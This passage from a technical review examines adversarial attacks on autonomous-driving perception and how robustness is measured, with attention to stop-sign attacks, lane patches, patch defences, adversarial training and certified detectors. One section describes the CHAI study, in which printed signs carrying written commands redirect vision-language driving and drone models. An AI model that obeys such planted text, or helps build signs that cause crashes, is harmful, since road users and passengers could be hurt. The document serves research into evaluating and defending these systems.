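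### From frames to a drive

Whether an attack works for a whole approach depends on how its failures are spread over the frames. Suppose that it hides a sign in 90% of frames and that each frame is an independent draw. The chance that the sign stays hidden for 20 frames in a row, one second at a common camera rate, is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

so the car detects the sign at least once in 88% of drives.

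Real frames aren't independent. Two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show the sign at almost the same angle and in almost the same light, so if the detector misses it in one, it will probably miss it in the next. This makes long runs of misses more likely, even if the average attack success rate stays at 90%. If the attack succeeds or fails in groups of five frames, the sign stays hidden in all 20 frames in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of drives. If it succeeds or fails in all 20 frames together, the sign stays hidden throughout in 90% of drives.

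Many cars, however, use a tracker that starts to follow an object only after several detections in a row, so they don't act on a single detection. For example, a tracker in Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo needs four detections in a row and drops the object after six misses in a row. The table gives the chance that an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames gets through 20 frames under each rule.

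| How frames succeed or fail | One detection is enough | Four detections in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12% | 99.8% |
| In groups of five | 66% | 66% |
| All together | 90% | 90% |

Under the second rule, dependence between frames makes the attack less likely to succeed, because the few detections come in clusters long enough to start the tracker. A frame-level success rate of 90% can therefore mean success in anywhere from 12% to nearly 100% of drives. The formula for SysHA assumes partial dependence, in which frames within a stretch succeed or fail together and different stretches are independent.

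The attack's success also varies with distance. If it hides the sign in the first 18 frames of every approach but never in the last two, its average is still 90%, but a car that needs only one detection always detects the sign. More generally, if the 20 frames are independent but have different hiding rates, the chance of hiding the sign in all of them can't exceed the average rate raised to the power of 20. Unequal rates lower this chance, while conditions shared across frames raise it.

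An author can avoid these assumptions by reporting the outcome of each approach. Cao and colleagues measured the longest run of missed frames for printed patches on people. This measure also depends on the order of the frames, so it is more informative about a tracker's behaviour than an average is.

### Stop signs in a simulated drive

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked how often attacks that fool the detector in individual frames lead to a traffic violation. They used a closed-loop test, in which the detector's output controlled the car and so affected what happened next.

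Researchers printed altered stop signs, filmed them by the road from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often four detectors found them in each distance range. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign. At each moment, the simulator randomly kept or dropped the sign, using the detection rate measured for that distance. The results went through a tracker, Apollo's route planner and a speed controller. A drive counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

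Wang, Luo and colleagues summarize results for five attack and detector pairs, which included RP₂, SIB and FTE. Frame-level success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but none of the pairs caused a violation in ten drives at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The researchers conclude that the existing attacks have no effect on the whole system, because the tracker always picks up the sign before the car reaches its braking distance.

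The highest of these success rates, RP₂'s 71.2% on YOLOv2, is misleading for a more basic reason. The detector can hardly see a plain sign at a distance either:

| Distance from the sign | Plain sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

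The success rate is the average share of missed frames over nine distance ranges, four of which lie beyond 25 m. By the same calculation, the plain sign has a "success rate" of 66.4%. The stickers add less than 5 points, and between 10 and 20 m they make the sign slightly easier to detect. The gap between 71.2% and the 0% measured in a drive is therefore partly due to a badly chosen denominator, which includes many frames in which the detector misses even the plain sign.

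YOLOv2 is also a doubtful test case at higher speeds. The summary lists no violations for plain signs at any of the three speeds, but a later comparison, limited to cases in which the car always stopped for the plain sign, leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed how they selected training images for RP₂ and FTE. Earlier attacks sampled the sign's width in pixels uniformly from a range. But when a car approaches at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has width $w$ is proportional to $1/w^2$, because a distant sign stays small for a long time. The new version samples widths from this distribution. It also concentrates on distances between the car's braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can detect the sign, since hiding the sign within the braking distance no longer helps the attack.

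In the six cases they compare, violations rose from 0% to an average of 72%:

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The 10% needed a further change to the attack. The new FTE attack on YOLOv5 has a frame-level success rate of 62.3%, lower than the original RP₂ attack's 71.2%, but it causes a violation in every drive at 35 mph because it hides the sign at the distances that matter for braking. Higher speeds help the attacker because the car has to see the sign from farther away.

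The original attacks' zero violation rate also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 6.0 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop, and one that brakes more gently, at 3.4 m/s², needs about 36 m. With gentle braking, the car committed violations in 20% of drives under the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50% with Autoware.AI's. With hard braking, it committed none with either. The researchers report no rate for a plain sign under gentle braking, so some of these violations might have happened without the attack.

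One weakness of the test is that it drops detections at random, independently in each frame, so every simulated drive looks much like the average one. A real attack with a modest average success rate might hide the sign throughout a few drives in bad light, and a strong one might fail throughout a few others. Real violation rates would then be less extreme than the 0% and 100% in these results. The loop is also only partly closed, because braking changes the car's distance from the sign but not the image the detector receives.

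Attacks that succeed on individual frames sometimes also succeed over a whole drive. In the same simulator, an earlier patch printed on a T-shirt led to collisions with a pedestrian in 47% of drives, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The redesigned version led to collisions in 82%.

### Lane centring and the choice of outcome

An attack on a lane-centring system, which steers a car along its lane, faces fewer obstacles than one on a stop sign. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) misled such a system with a road patch that looks like dirt. They reported that the attack had a high success rate against the model and caused collisions.

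The difference makes sense because the patch lies directly in the car's path, so it looks largest when it matters most. The system also steers continuously, so a brief error can be enough to take the car out of its lane. At 65 mph, a heading that is off by 2 degrees moves a car sideways by about 1 m every second. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m on each side, so it would cross the line in just under a second. A stop-sign attack at normal speeds may have to work for several seconds.

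The steering error also changes the next camera image, because the car sees the patch from a different position. A recording of the road can't reproduce this. An attack computed for a car in the middle of the lane might lose its effect as the car drifts, or the drift might bring more of the patch into view.

Few studies appear to test attacks on a whole driving system. *PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 23 papers on attacks against camera-based detection and found that 20 of them (86.96%) tested only the model. The paper also introduces a simulation platform, PASS, to make whole-system tests easier. The platform connects a driving simulator to modular driving software or to complete systems such as Apollo, OpenPilot and Autoware, and researchers can add an attack as a plug-in. It records frame-level success as well as collisions, traffic violations such as leaving the lane, and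 trip delays.

The outcome measured has to fit the attack. A false obstacle can make a car brake hard on an empty road without causing a collision or violation. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* counts such braking as a success, but a test that recorded only collisions might report a 0% success rate for the same drive.

Hu and colleagues used PASS for two public competitions. In one task, teams designed patches for the side of a truck to try to make a self-driving car crash into it. One patch fooled the detector in more than 60% of cases but caused no crash, because the tracker kept following the truck when the detector missed it. A few other patches hid the truck long enough to cause collisions.

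These results are comparable only if researchers use the same scenario, because the distance at which the car first sees the object and the distance it needs to stop can determine the outcome. The first version of PASS had 45 stop-sign scenarios and almost 1,000 traffic-light scenarios, with different roads, speed limits, weather and lighting. Simulation makes this variety affordable (Hu and colleagues put the cost of a fully equipped test vehicle at $250,000), but a collision rate is only as realistic as the simulated camera images and vehicle response. Researchers also need control runs without an attack, because the simulated car may crash anyway.

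### Signs with written commands

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, attacked such systems with signs that carry written commands. One of their targets was DriveLM, which takes six camera images, asks a language model a series of questions about the scene and outputs an action such as braking or turning left.

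The attack first uses another language model to generate short commands, tries them on the target and keeps a small dictionary of candidates. A search then chooses among these commands and adjusts the colours of the letters and the background. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's parameters, but has to query it repeatedly and know its operator's instructions. The search looks for one sign that works in several images, because the attacker won't know exactly what the car's camera will record.

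When the DriveLM system used GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, it chose the attacker's action in 81.78% of cases with the sign. Without a sign, it still chose that action in 6.22% of cases, since the model doesn't always give the same answer to the same image. On images that the search hadn't used, the rates were 81.92% with a sign and 2.08% without. On the same unused images, InternVL, a smaller open model, chose the attacker's action in 51.25% of cases with a sign and 33.08% without, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

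No norm budget applies to this attack, because its effect depends on the meaning of the command on the sign, which a few strokes of paint can reverse and a change to every pixel can leave intact. Burbano and colleagues did not try to hide the text from people, although they found that Spanish, Chinese and mixed commands such as "Turn izquierda" also worked.

The attacker's limits are instead described by the sign's size and position, the length of the text, and the number of candidate commands and queries. Area alone would be a poor measure of them. In the team's drone-landing test, an optimised patch without words that covered 5.5% of the image raised the success rate from 0% to only 10%, and one that covered 64% raised it to 40%. Those patches attacked a different model, LLaVA, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the written signs on GPT-4o.

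A plain sign is a useful control here, as random patterns are for patches. Burbano and colleagues tested plain signs in cases where the attacker wanted the car to proceed. With GPT-4o, commands from the dictionary in simple colours such as black on white succeeded 66.15% of the time, compared with 84.23% for the fully optimised signs. Most of the effect therefore came from legible words, so an attacker could achieve much of it with a handwritten sign.

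The 81.78% comes from still images in nuScenes, to which the researchers added the sign digitally. The car's next image never depended on the model's answer, so the figure is not the share of drives that ended badly. The researchers also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car that faced another robot. GPT-4o's output was to proceed in 87.76% of cases with the sign on the other robot and 92.50% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.28% without a sign. These rates also come from sets of photographs, not complete drives.

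The team's closed-loop test used a simulated drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without an attack, it always landed on the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone landed there in 92% of runs. This figure can't be used to estimate how often DriveLM would hit a pedestrian, because a car in traffic makes such choices many times a second and may have other systems that can overrule the language model.

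## Stronger attacks and proofs

Most of the tests so far measure how much damage one attack does. Showing that a model is robust is harder, because it must withstand every change within the budget, including ones nobody has tried. A stronger attack can reveal that a model is less robust than it seemed, while a proof can establish a minimum level of robustness.

### Upper and lower bounds

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under the worst change that the budget allows. Nobody can measure this directly for a large model because there are too many possible changes. An attack tries only some of them, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A proof covers all of them but usually fails for some images on which the model is robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound.

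Suppose a model classifies 45% of images correctly under a weak attack and 30% under a strong one, and a proof guarantees its robustness on 12%. Its robust accuracy is then between 12% and 30%, because the strong attack lowers the upper bound from 45%. Whether the model is robust on the remaining 18% of images is unknown, since neither the attacks nor the proof succeeded on them. A measured attack success rate is a lower bound, so a rate of 70% means that the best possible attack succeeds at least 70% of the time.

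Both bounds have to refer to the same model, images, budget and definition of a correct output. This is easy to get wrong with proofs, because many apply only to a modified version of the model.

### How a test comes to be too weak

A search with few or very small steps may end before it has used the full perturbation budget, as in some of the camera tests above. A search from a single starting point can get stuck, so careful researchers start from several random points and keep the worst result for the model.

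Some defences also make gradients useless. Rounding pixel values usually erases tiny changes to the image, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. If a defence is randomised, the gradient differs on every run. Harmful perturbations may still exist, but PGD has no reliable direction to follow. An attacker can often get around this by using a smooth approximation of the rounding or averaging the gradient over many random runs.

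Researchers may also compute a perturbation on the detector alone and then check whether a defensive filter removes it. This tells them little about an attacker who knows about the filter. An adaptive attack includes the filter in the search for a perturbation.

Some results should not occur if the search works well, so they are useful warning signs:

- Random noise or a one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack with the same budget.
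- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, as the Square Attack did in *LiDAR-SHIELD*.
- An attacker who knows more does less damage, although they could have reused the simpler attack.
- The model scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones, although the attacker could have left the images alone.
- The model still recognises objects at a budget large enough to turn every image plain grey.

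*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the first of these signs in a test of stop-sign detection. YOLOv8 had an mAP of 70.5 under random noise, 72.7 under one-step FGSM and 95.1 under the many-step Auto-PGD. The researchers suggest that Auto-PGD has little effect when the detector has only one class to find. That can't explain why FGSM left a lower mAP than Auto-PGD, because Auto-PGD could have made the same change at the same budget. Either the budgets differed a good deal or Auto-PGD's search went wrong.

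Auto-PGD was the strongest attack in the same study's other task, estimating the distance to the car ahead. When that car was within 20 m, Auto-PGD caused an average error of 34.5 m, compared with 18.3 m for FGSM. The problem therefore seems specific to the stop-sign test, and it affects the defence results too. Blurring the Auto-PGD images raised mAP from 95.1 to 98.8, but this is little evidence that blurring protects against an effective attack.

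### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In research on image classifiers, the standard way to avoid weak tests is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, the white-box attack FAB, and the black-box Square Attack. The settings are the same for every model, dataset and norm, so researchers can't choose weak settings when testing their own defences.

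AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. This can be much stricter than reporting accuracy under the strongest single attack. If two attacks each make a classifier mislabel half of the images, its accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but could be anywhere from 0% to 50% when an image must be classified correctly under both.

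*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it had more than 120 models by then and gave two figures for each: accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack had achieved. The second figure is needed because a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to an unusual defence. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but points out that it lists no undefended models, so readers can't see how much a defence lowers clean accuracy. The newest robust models have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between defended and undefended models, but it remains substantial.

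Detection has no full equivalent, which Winter and colleagues attribute partly to the many ways a detector can fail. Scoring is another obstacle because average precision ranks the boxes from all images together, so no single image passes or fails, and there is no obvious way to pick the worst attack for each one. Researchers could instead score each object, counting a car as detected only if the detector finds it under every attack, but this would leave out phantom objects. For segmentation, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* comes closest, reporting the worst score across several attacks. Neither task has a long-running public leaderboard on which later attacks correct earlier scores. Patches and altered LiDAR scans would each need their own set of attacks.

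### Patch defences under adaptive attacks

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) presented the first shared benchmark for patch defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, at the computer vision conference ICCV. They tested 11 defences on 11 detectors. They used 13 attacks to make 94 patches and pasted these onto photographs from INRIA and COCO, which gave 94,000 images. The task was to detect people, mostly in everyday scenes rather than views from a car.

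The table covers six of the defences. It shows the average precision for people under hiding attacks, first as a mean and then as the lowest value for any detector and attack. Without a defence, the mean is 30.7. The last column summarises a separate test with adaptive attacks.

| Defence | Method | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model finds unusual regions | 76.5 | 55.8 | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
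| PAD | Large segmentation model finds regions that don't fit the scene | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Trained detector finds patches | 75.9 | 46.9 | More vulnerable than PAD |
| LGS | Smooths areas with abrupt pixel changes | 71.6 | 29.6 | Fairly easy to bypass |
| SAC | Trained model outlines and removes patches | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easy to bypass |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model finds and repairs patches | 56.2 | 12.0 | Less vulnerable than NutNet |

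The top three defences have nearly the same mean score, but their lowest scores differ by up to 15 points. Zheng and colleagues call the main test the worst case because the attacker knows the detector. However, the attacker doesn't know the defence, so even the lowest scores are only upper bounds on a defended system's worst-case score.

In the adaptive test, the attacker can evade LGS, which detects abrupt pixel changes, by adding a term to the loss that makes the patch smooth. Jedi and Zmask perform better because they detect properties that the attacker cannot suppress without weakening the patch.

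PAD's good result is less convincing. Zheng and colleagues explain that its segmentation model is so complex that an attacker can hardly optimise through it, and that DIFFender's randomness hinders the search in a similar way. Harmful patches may therefore exist that the attack did not find. The team takes its definition of an adaptive attack from a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who warn in the title that obfuscated gradients "give a false sense of security". An attack that approximates PAD's segmentation step or uses only the final output would be a better test. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, and in the team's trials with printed patches it often mistook people for patches.

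Defences that learn what patches look like can also fail against unfamiliar patches, even when the attacker hasn't adapted the patch to the defence. SAC's training data did not include AdvCloak patches, and AP under that attack was only 4.2 with SAC in place. Retraining SAC on a wider range of patches, still without AdvCloak, raised AP to 71.3.

### Adversarial training on one attack or several

Adversarial training means training the detector on attacked images. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on VOC photographs altered by different attacks, then tested it against eight attack settings. The table gives mAP on clean images, under three of these settings, and under the worst of all eight.

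| Training images | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | Worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

A detector trained on one attack remains vulnerable to some others. Training on a mixture of OSFD and EBAD, two attacks with different aims, raises the worst score by 11 points over training on OSFD alone and lowers the score on clean images by only half a point. Adding clean photographs to the training set mostly makes the detector worse. With 25% attacked images instead of 100%, the CAA-trained detector gained about 2 points on clean images but fell from 53.0 to 23.0 under OSFD.

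The first row is the right baseline because fine-tuning on clean VOC images alone raised mAP under EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Fine-tuning probably helped because the detector was originally trained on COCO.

These results may still overstate robustness. The detector trained on EBAD scores 68.7 on clean images but 70.0 under EBAD at ε = 10, and the one trained on OSFD also scores slightly higher under two of the attacks than on clean images. This should rarely happen if the attacks were optimized against the trained detectors. Most likely, the test images came from attacks on the original YOLOv3. If so, the table measures how well training protects against perturbations made for the original model, and attacks computed on the trained detectors could lower every score.

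### Weak and strong attackers in AdROD

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends a driving detector by changing it for every frame. A second network turns random noise into small changes to the detector's weights, producing ten slightly different detectors. Each receives a copy of the image with the pixels shuffled differently within small blocks. A patch may hide a sign from some detectors but seldom from all ten, so the system uses their disagreement to recover hidden objects.

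The researchers define two attackers. The weak attacker optimises the patch on the undefended detector. The strong attacker can know the whole defence, including the network that generates the detectors, but not the random numbers used for the current frame. This attacker prepares a patch by generating some detectors of their own and looking for a pattern that works on all of them. The table gives success rates for patches on stop signs in COCO images.

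| Attacker | Detectors generated | Undefended detector | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| Strong, knows the generator | 2 | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| Strong, knows the generator | 10 | 22.2% | 15.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that AdROD remains robust against adaptive attackers. But the attacker who uses ten detectors does worse than the weak attacker, which is one of the warning signs above. The ten-detector patch barely works even on the undefended detector, so the search probably failed to find a good pattern. The team also tried a patch that reduces the disagreement between the detectors. It did worse too, although the attacker could have kept the earlier patch.

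The best measure of AdROD's weakness is therefore the 25.7%, though a better search might raise it. In a separate test with another team's camera, patches made without knowledge of the defence succeeded in up to 34.5% of frames, but the published rates are consistent with samples of only about 30 frames. AdROD is still a clear improvement over the undefended detector, which those patches fooled in more than 70% of frames. On clean images, AdROD lowers mAP from 56.2 to 54.1. Running the extra detectors continuously takes 13 times as long per image, but another version runs them only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

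The choice of test attack again greatly affects the results when AdROD is compared with adversarial training. A detector trained on patched stop signs was about as robust as AdROD on stop signs, but patches on cars still fooled it in 50% to 61% of frames, compared with 25% to 29% for AdROD.

### A certificate for detectors

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents median smoothing, which gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular attack. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each copy and takes the median of every box coordinate.

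Write $f(x)$ for one coordinate, such as the left edge of a car's box, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the noise and $h_p(x)$ for the $p$-th percentile of $f$ over the noisy copies. For every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_2 < \epsilon$, the median satisfies

$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \;\le\; h_{50\%}(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

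where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A small perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. The share of copies in which the edge lies to the left of some point can therefore change only by a limited amount.

If ε equals σ, the two percentiles are about 16 and 84. Suppose the 16th percentile of the left edge's position is pixel 396 and the 84th is pixel 405. No perturbation within the limit can then move the median left edge outside that range. The same calculation gives a range for each of the other three edges.

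Taking either end of each coordinate's range gives 16 possible boxes, and the method checks the one with the lowest IoU with the true box. For a true box of 100 × 100 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.81 if each edge can move 5 pixels either way, which passes a threshold of 0.5. It falls to 0.36, which fails, if each edge can move 20 pixels. The method treats the label as a fifth coordinate, which must be the same at both percentiles.

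Detectors return different numbers of boxes for different noisy copies of an image, so Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position or confidence and group them by label or image region. They fill empty places with infinity. If a box's coordinates reach infinity within the certified range, an attack might make the box disappear, so the method doesn't certify it.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, not to the original one. It holds at a chosen confidence level, because the percentiles are estimated from a finite sample. Chiang and colleagues illustrate their certificates with a tiny L2 limit of 0.36, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 640 × 480 image, this changes each value by about 0.1 on the usual 0–255 scale. Turning a black square of 20 × 20 pixels white, as in the first section, is a change with an L2 norm about a hundred times as large.

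Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy, because a box is kept only if the detector finds it in more than half of the noisy copies. Faint or small objects can therefore be missed even without an attack. Removing most of the noise before detection reduces this problem. The method needs about 2,000 detector runs per image, which would take more than a minute at 30 runs per second.

To prove robustness against patches, a defence called ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many partly masked copies of the image, so that the mask covers the whole patch in some of them. If the detector still finds an object in those copies wherever the patch might be, no patch within the assumed size and number can hide it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, ObjectSeeker lowered clean mAP only from 56.2 to 55.7 but took 97 times as long as the plain detector. One set of stop-sign patches still succeeded in 65.1% of frames,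 compared with 72.8% without a defence. The proof covers only objects that the detector can still recognise after masking, so these successes don't contradict it.

Zheng and colleagues compared certified and uncertified defences under T-SEA patches. With one patch on YOLOv3, NutNet reached an AP of 87.4 and ObjectSeeker 69.2. Because both figures come from a single attack, they are only upper bounds on AP under the strongest attack. The comparison omits ObjectSeeker's certified AP, a lower bound that is the main reason to use it.

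### LipSSD is tested, not proved

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, limit how strongly a detector can react to any change in the image. A network $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image and perturbation. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a network built from layers with a constant of 1 also has a constant of at most 1. The researchers rebuilt most of SSD, an older detector, in this way. One layer has a constant of 3, which only loosens the overall limit.

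Such a limit could be the basis for a proof of robustness, but LipSSD has no such proof. The part that predicts the box coordinates has no limit, and the usual steps that discard weak and duplicate boxes are unchanged. Lébé and colleagues state that their work "does not provide a certified detector in this sense". Its robustness figures come from six white-box attacks, so they are upper bounds. SLipSSD in the table is a variant with a looser limit.

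| Detector | KITTI, clean | KITTI, worst of six, L2 = 1 | VOC, clean | VOC, worst of six, L2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 79.8 | 20.9 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 7.0 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 56.6 | 16.6 |

On KITTI, LipSSD scores 3 points lower than SSD in clean mAP but keeps three times as much mAP under the worst attack. On VOC, its clean mAP is 22 points lower, and it still loses most of its score under attack. The KITTI test is much gentler because its L2 limit is lower and its larger images spread the change over more values. KITTI images measure 1024 × 1024 pixels and VOC images 300 × 300, so the average change per colour value can be about 0.14 levels on KITTI and 1.5 on VOC.

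The researchers also combined SLipSSD with adversarial training and tested it on VOC at an L2 limit of 5. The combined detector beat an adversarially trained SSD by up to 15 points under all four attacks that neither had seen in training. However, an attacker who could choose the worst of the six attacks would leave the combined detector with a slightly lower mAP, 13.2 compared with 15.1 for the adversarially trained SSD.

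## Comparing results across datasets and models

Two studies can run the same attack on the same type of detector with the same budget and report very different drops in accuracy. For example, two teams ran EBAD with an L∞ limit of 10 levels out of 255 against a COCO-trained YOLOv3 from the MMDetection library. mAP fell by 71% (from 75.8 to 22.0) on the VOC photographs that Winter and colleagues used, but by only 20% (from 52.8 to 42.4) on the COCO photographs that Nguyen and colleagues used.

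Differences between the photographs probably explain much of the gap. EBAD tries to relabel one chosen object per image. COCO photographs contain more than seven labelled objects on average and VOC photographs fewer than three, so one wrong label lowers the score less on COCO. But Nguyen's team also stopped the search after ten queries, and the two YOLOv3 models may have had different weights. The published numbers aren't enough to separate these causes.

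### Twelve attacks with few settings in common

Winter and colleagues list the original test settings of twelve recent attacks. The table shows seven of them.

| Attack | Aim | Measure of the perturbation | Measure of the damage | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | Change labels | L∞ | Success rate | COCO, VOC |
| CAA | Change labels | L∞ | Success rate | COCO, VOC |
| OSFD | Any error | L∞ | mAP | 2,000 images from VOC |
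| ShiftAttack | Move boxes | L2, SSIM | Success rate | COCO, VOC |
| ASC | Hide objects | Number of changed pixels | Success rate | COCO, Cityscapes, BDD100K |
| PhantomSponges | Invent objects, slow the detector | L2 | Invented objects, time, recall | BDD100K, two traffic sign datasets, VOC |
| T-SEA | Hide people | None | AP for people | INRIA, people in COCO and CCTV images |

Of the twelve, only EBAD, CAA and one other context-based attack share the same aim, norm, type of damage measure and pair of datasets. Even so, EBAD and CAA define ε differently.

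In this list, only ASC and PhantomSponges report tests on driving data. Both include BDD100K, but they share no measure of perturbation or damage, so no two results in the list can be compared directly on street scenes.

Nguyen and colleagues describe similar differences in older work. Some authors use a whole dataset, while others use a subset or private video. Some attack every class and others only one. The number of permitted queries also varies widely, reaching 100,000 in some papers.

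### Clean scores and two kinds of fall

Suppose an attack lowers detector A from 80 to 40 mAP and detector B from 50 to 30. Detector B has the smaller absolute drop (20 points against 40) and the smaller relative drop (40% against 50%), but detector A still has the higher mAP under attack.

| Question | Figure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well does the detector work under this attack? | mAP under attack | 40 | 30 |
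| How many points does the attack cost? | Absolute fall | 40 | 20 |
| What share of its clean score does the detector lose? | Relative fall | 50% | 40% |

On these numbers, detector A is the better choice for a car, since it scores higher both with and without the attack. Detector B's smaller drop in score matters more to a researcher studying why some detectors resist attacks. If some feature of B's design limits the drop, it might be worth adding to A.

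In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, PhantomSponges lowered YOLOX from 87.5 to about 70.8 mAP and YOLOv3 from 75.8 to 63.7. YOLOX lost more in points (16.7 against 12.1) and as a share of its clean score (19.1% against 16.0%), but still scored higher under attack.

A relative drop can also look dramatic when the clean score is low. For example, a fall from 4 to 2 mAP is a 50% drop. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, therefore treats absolute differences as the main result and gives percentages only alongside them.

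Publishing both the clean score and the score under attack also lets readers check the percentages. Nguyen and colleagues report that YOLOv3 scores 45.0 under both DPAttack and a single-query TOG attack, but they list a fall of 22.68% for DPAttack and 14.77% for TOG. A fall from their stated clean score of 52.8 to 45.0 is 14.77%. A fall of 22.68% would require a clean score of 58.2, so either DPAttack was tested on a different model or the figure is wrong.

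They also suggest a measure called effective robustness, which compares a detector's score under attack with the score one would expect from its clean accuracy:

$$\rho_{\text{eff}}(f) = \text{perf}_{\text{adv}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{perf}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve fitted to the clean and attacked scores of many models. A straight line through Winter's seven detectors under PhantomSponges predicts about 78 mAP for YOLOX and 61 for YOLOv3. YOLOX scores about 7 points below its prediction, and YOLOv3 about 3 points above. Removing DINO from the fit reduces the YOLOX shortfall to about 3 points, so seven detectors are too few for a reliable curve.

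### Object classes, object sizes and resolution

The choice of classes affects how far an attack lowers mAP. If an attack hides every car and affects nothing else, the AP for cars might fall from 80 to 0. mAP would then fall by 8 points if averaged over the ten nuScenes classes, but by 27 if averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists, as on KITTI.

Object size has a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from relative drops in mAP that small objects are more vulnerable. For a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone, EBAD images computed using other models cut mAP by 27.23% for small objects and 13.50% for large ones. Their table lists only percentages, but these are consistent with clean scores of 22.4 for small objects and 51.1 for large ones. With those scores, small objects lost 6.1 points and large objects lost 6.9, so small objects look more vulnerable only because their clean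 score is lower.

The baseline can't explain every such gap. The largest version of Grounding DINO in the test, a newer detector trained on images and text, lost 11.89% on small objects and 1.46% on large ones. A fall of 1.46% is at most 1.5 points, whatever the clean score. The standard YOLOv3, however, lost slightly less on small objects (20.83%) than on large ones (22.37%), although the paper lists it among the detectors that did much worse on small objects.

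Differences in the mix of object sizes between datasets can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose one attack hides 80% of small objects and 30% of large ones, and a fifth of the objects in its dataset are small. Its overall success rate is 40%. Another attack hides 70% of small objects and 20% of large ones, but four fifths of the objects in its dataset are small. Its overall success rate is 60%, although it is weaker on both sizes.

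Two models given the same photograph can process it at different resolutions, which changes the size of every object in pixels. A pedestrian of 40 × 100 pixels in a nuScenes image covers 4,000 pixels, which counts as medium-sized under the COCO rules. If the model first shrinks the image from 1600 to 704 pixels in width, the pedestrian covers fewer than 800 pixels and counts as small.

### The subset, the training data and the weights

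To save time, Nguyen and colleagues ran one experiment on 500 random COCO images instead of all 5,000. With apparently the same settings, EBAD lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN by 22.37% on the full set and 17.44% on the subset. For YOLOv3, the drops were 21.97% and 22.83%. Faster R-CNN was therefore the more vulnerable model on the full set, but YOLOv3 was more vulnerable on the subset. COCO has 80 classes, so 500 images contain fewer than 50 objects per class on average and only a handful for the rarest classes. Each of those rare classes counts as much as "person" in the mAP.

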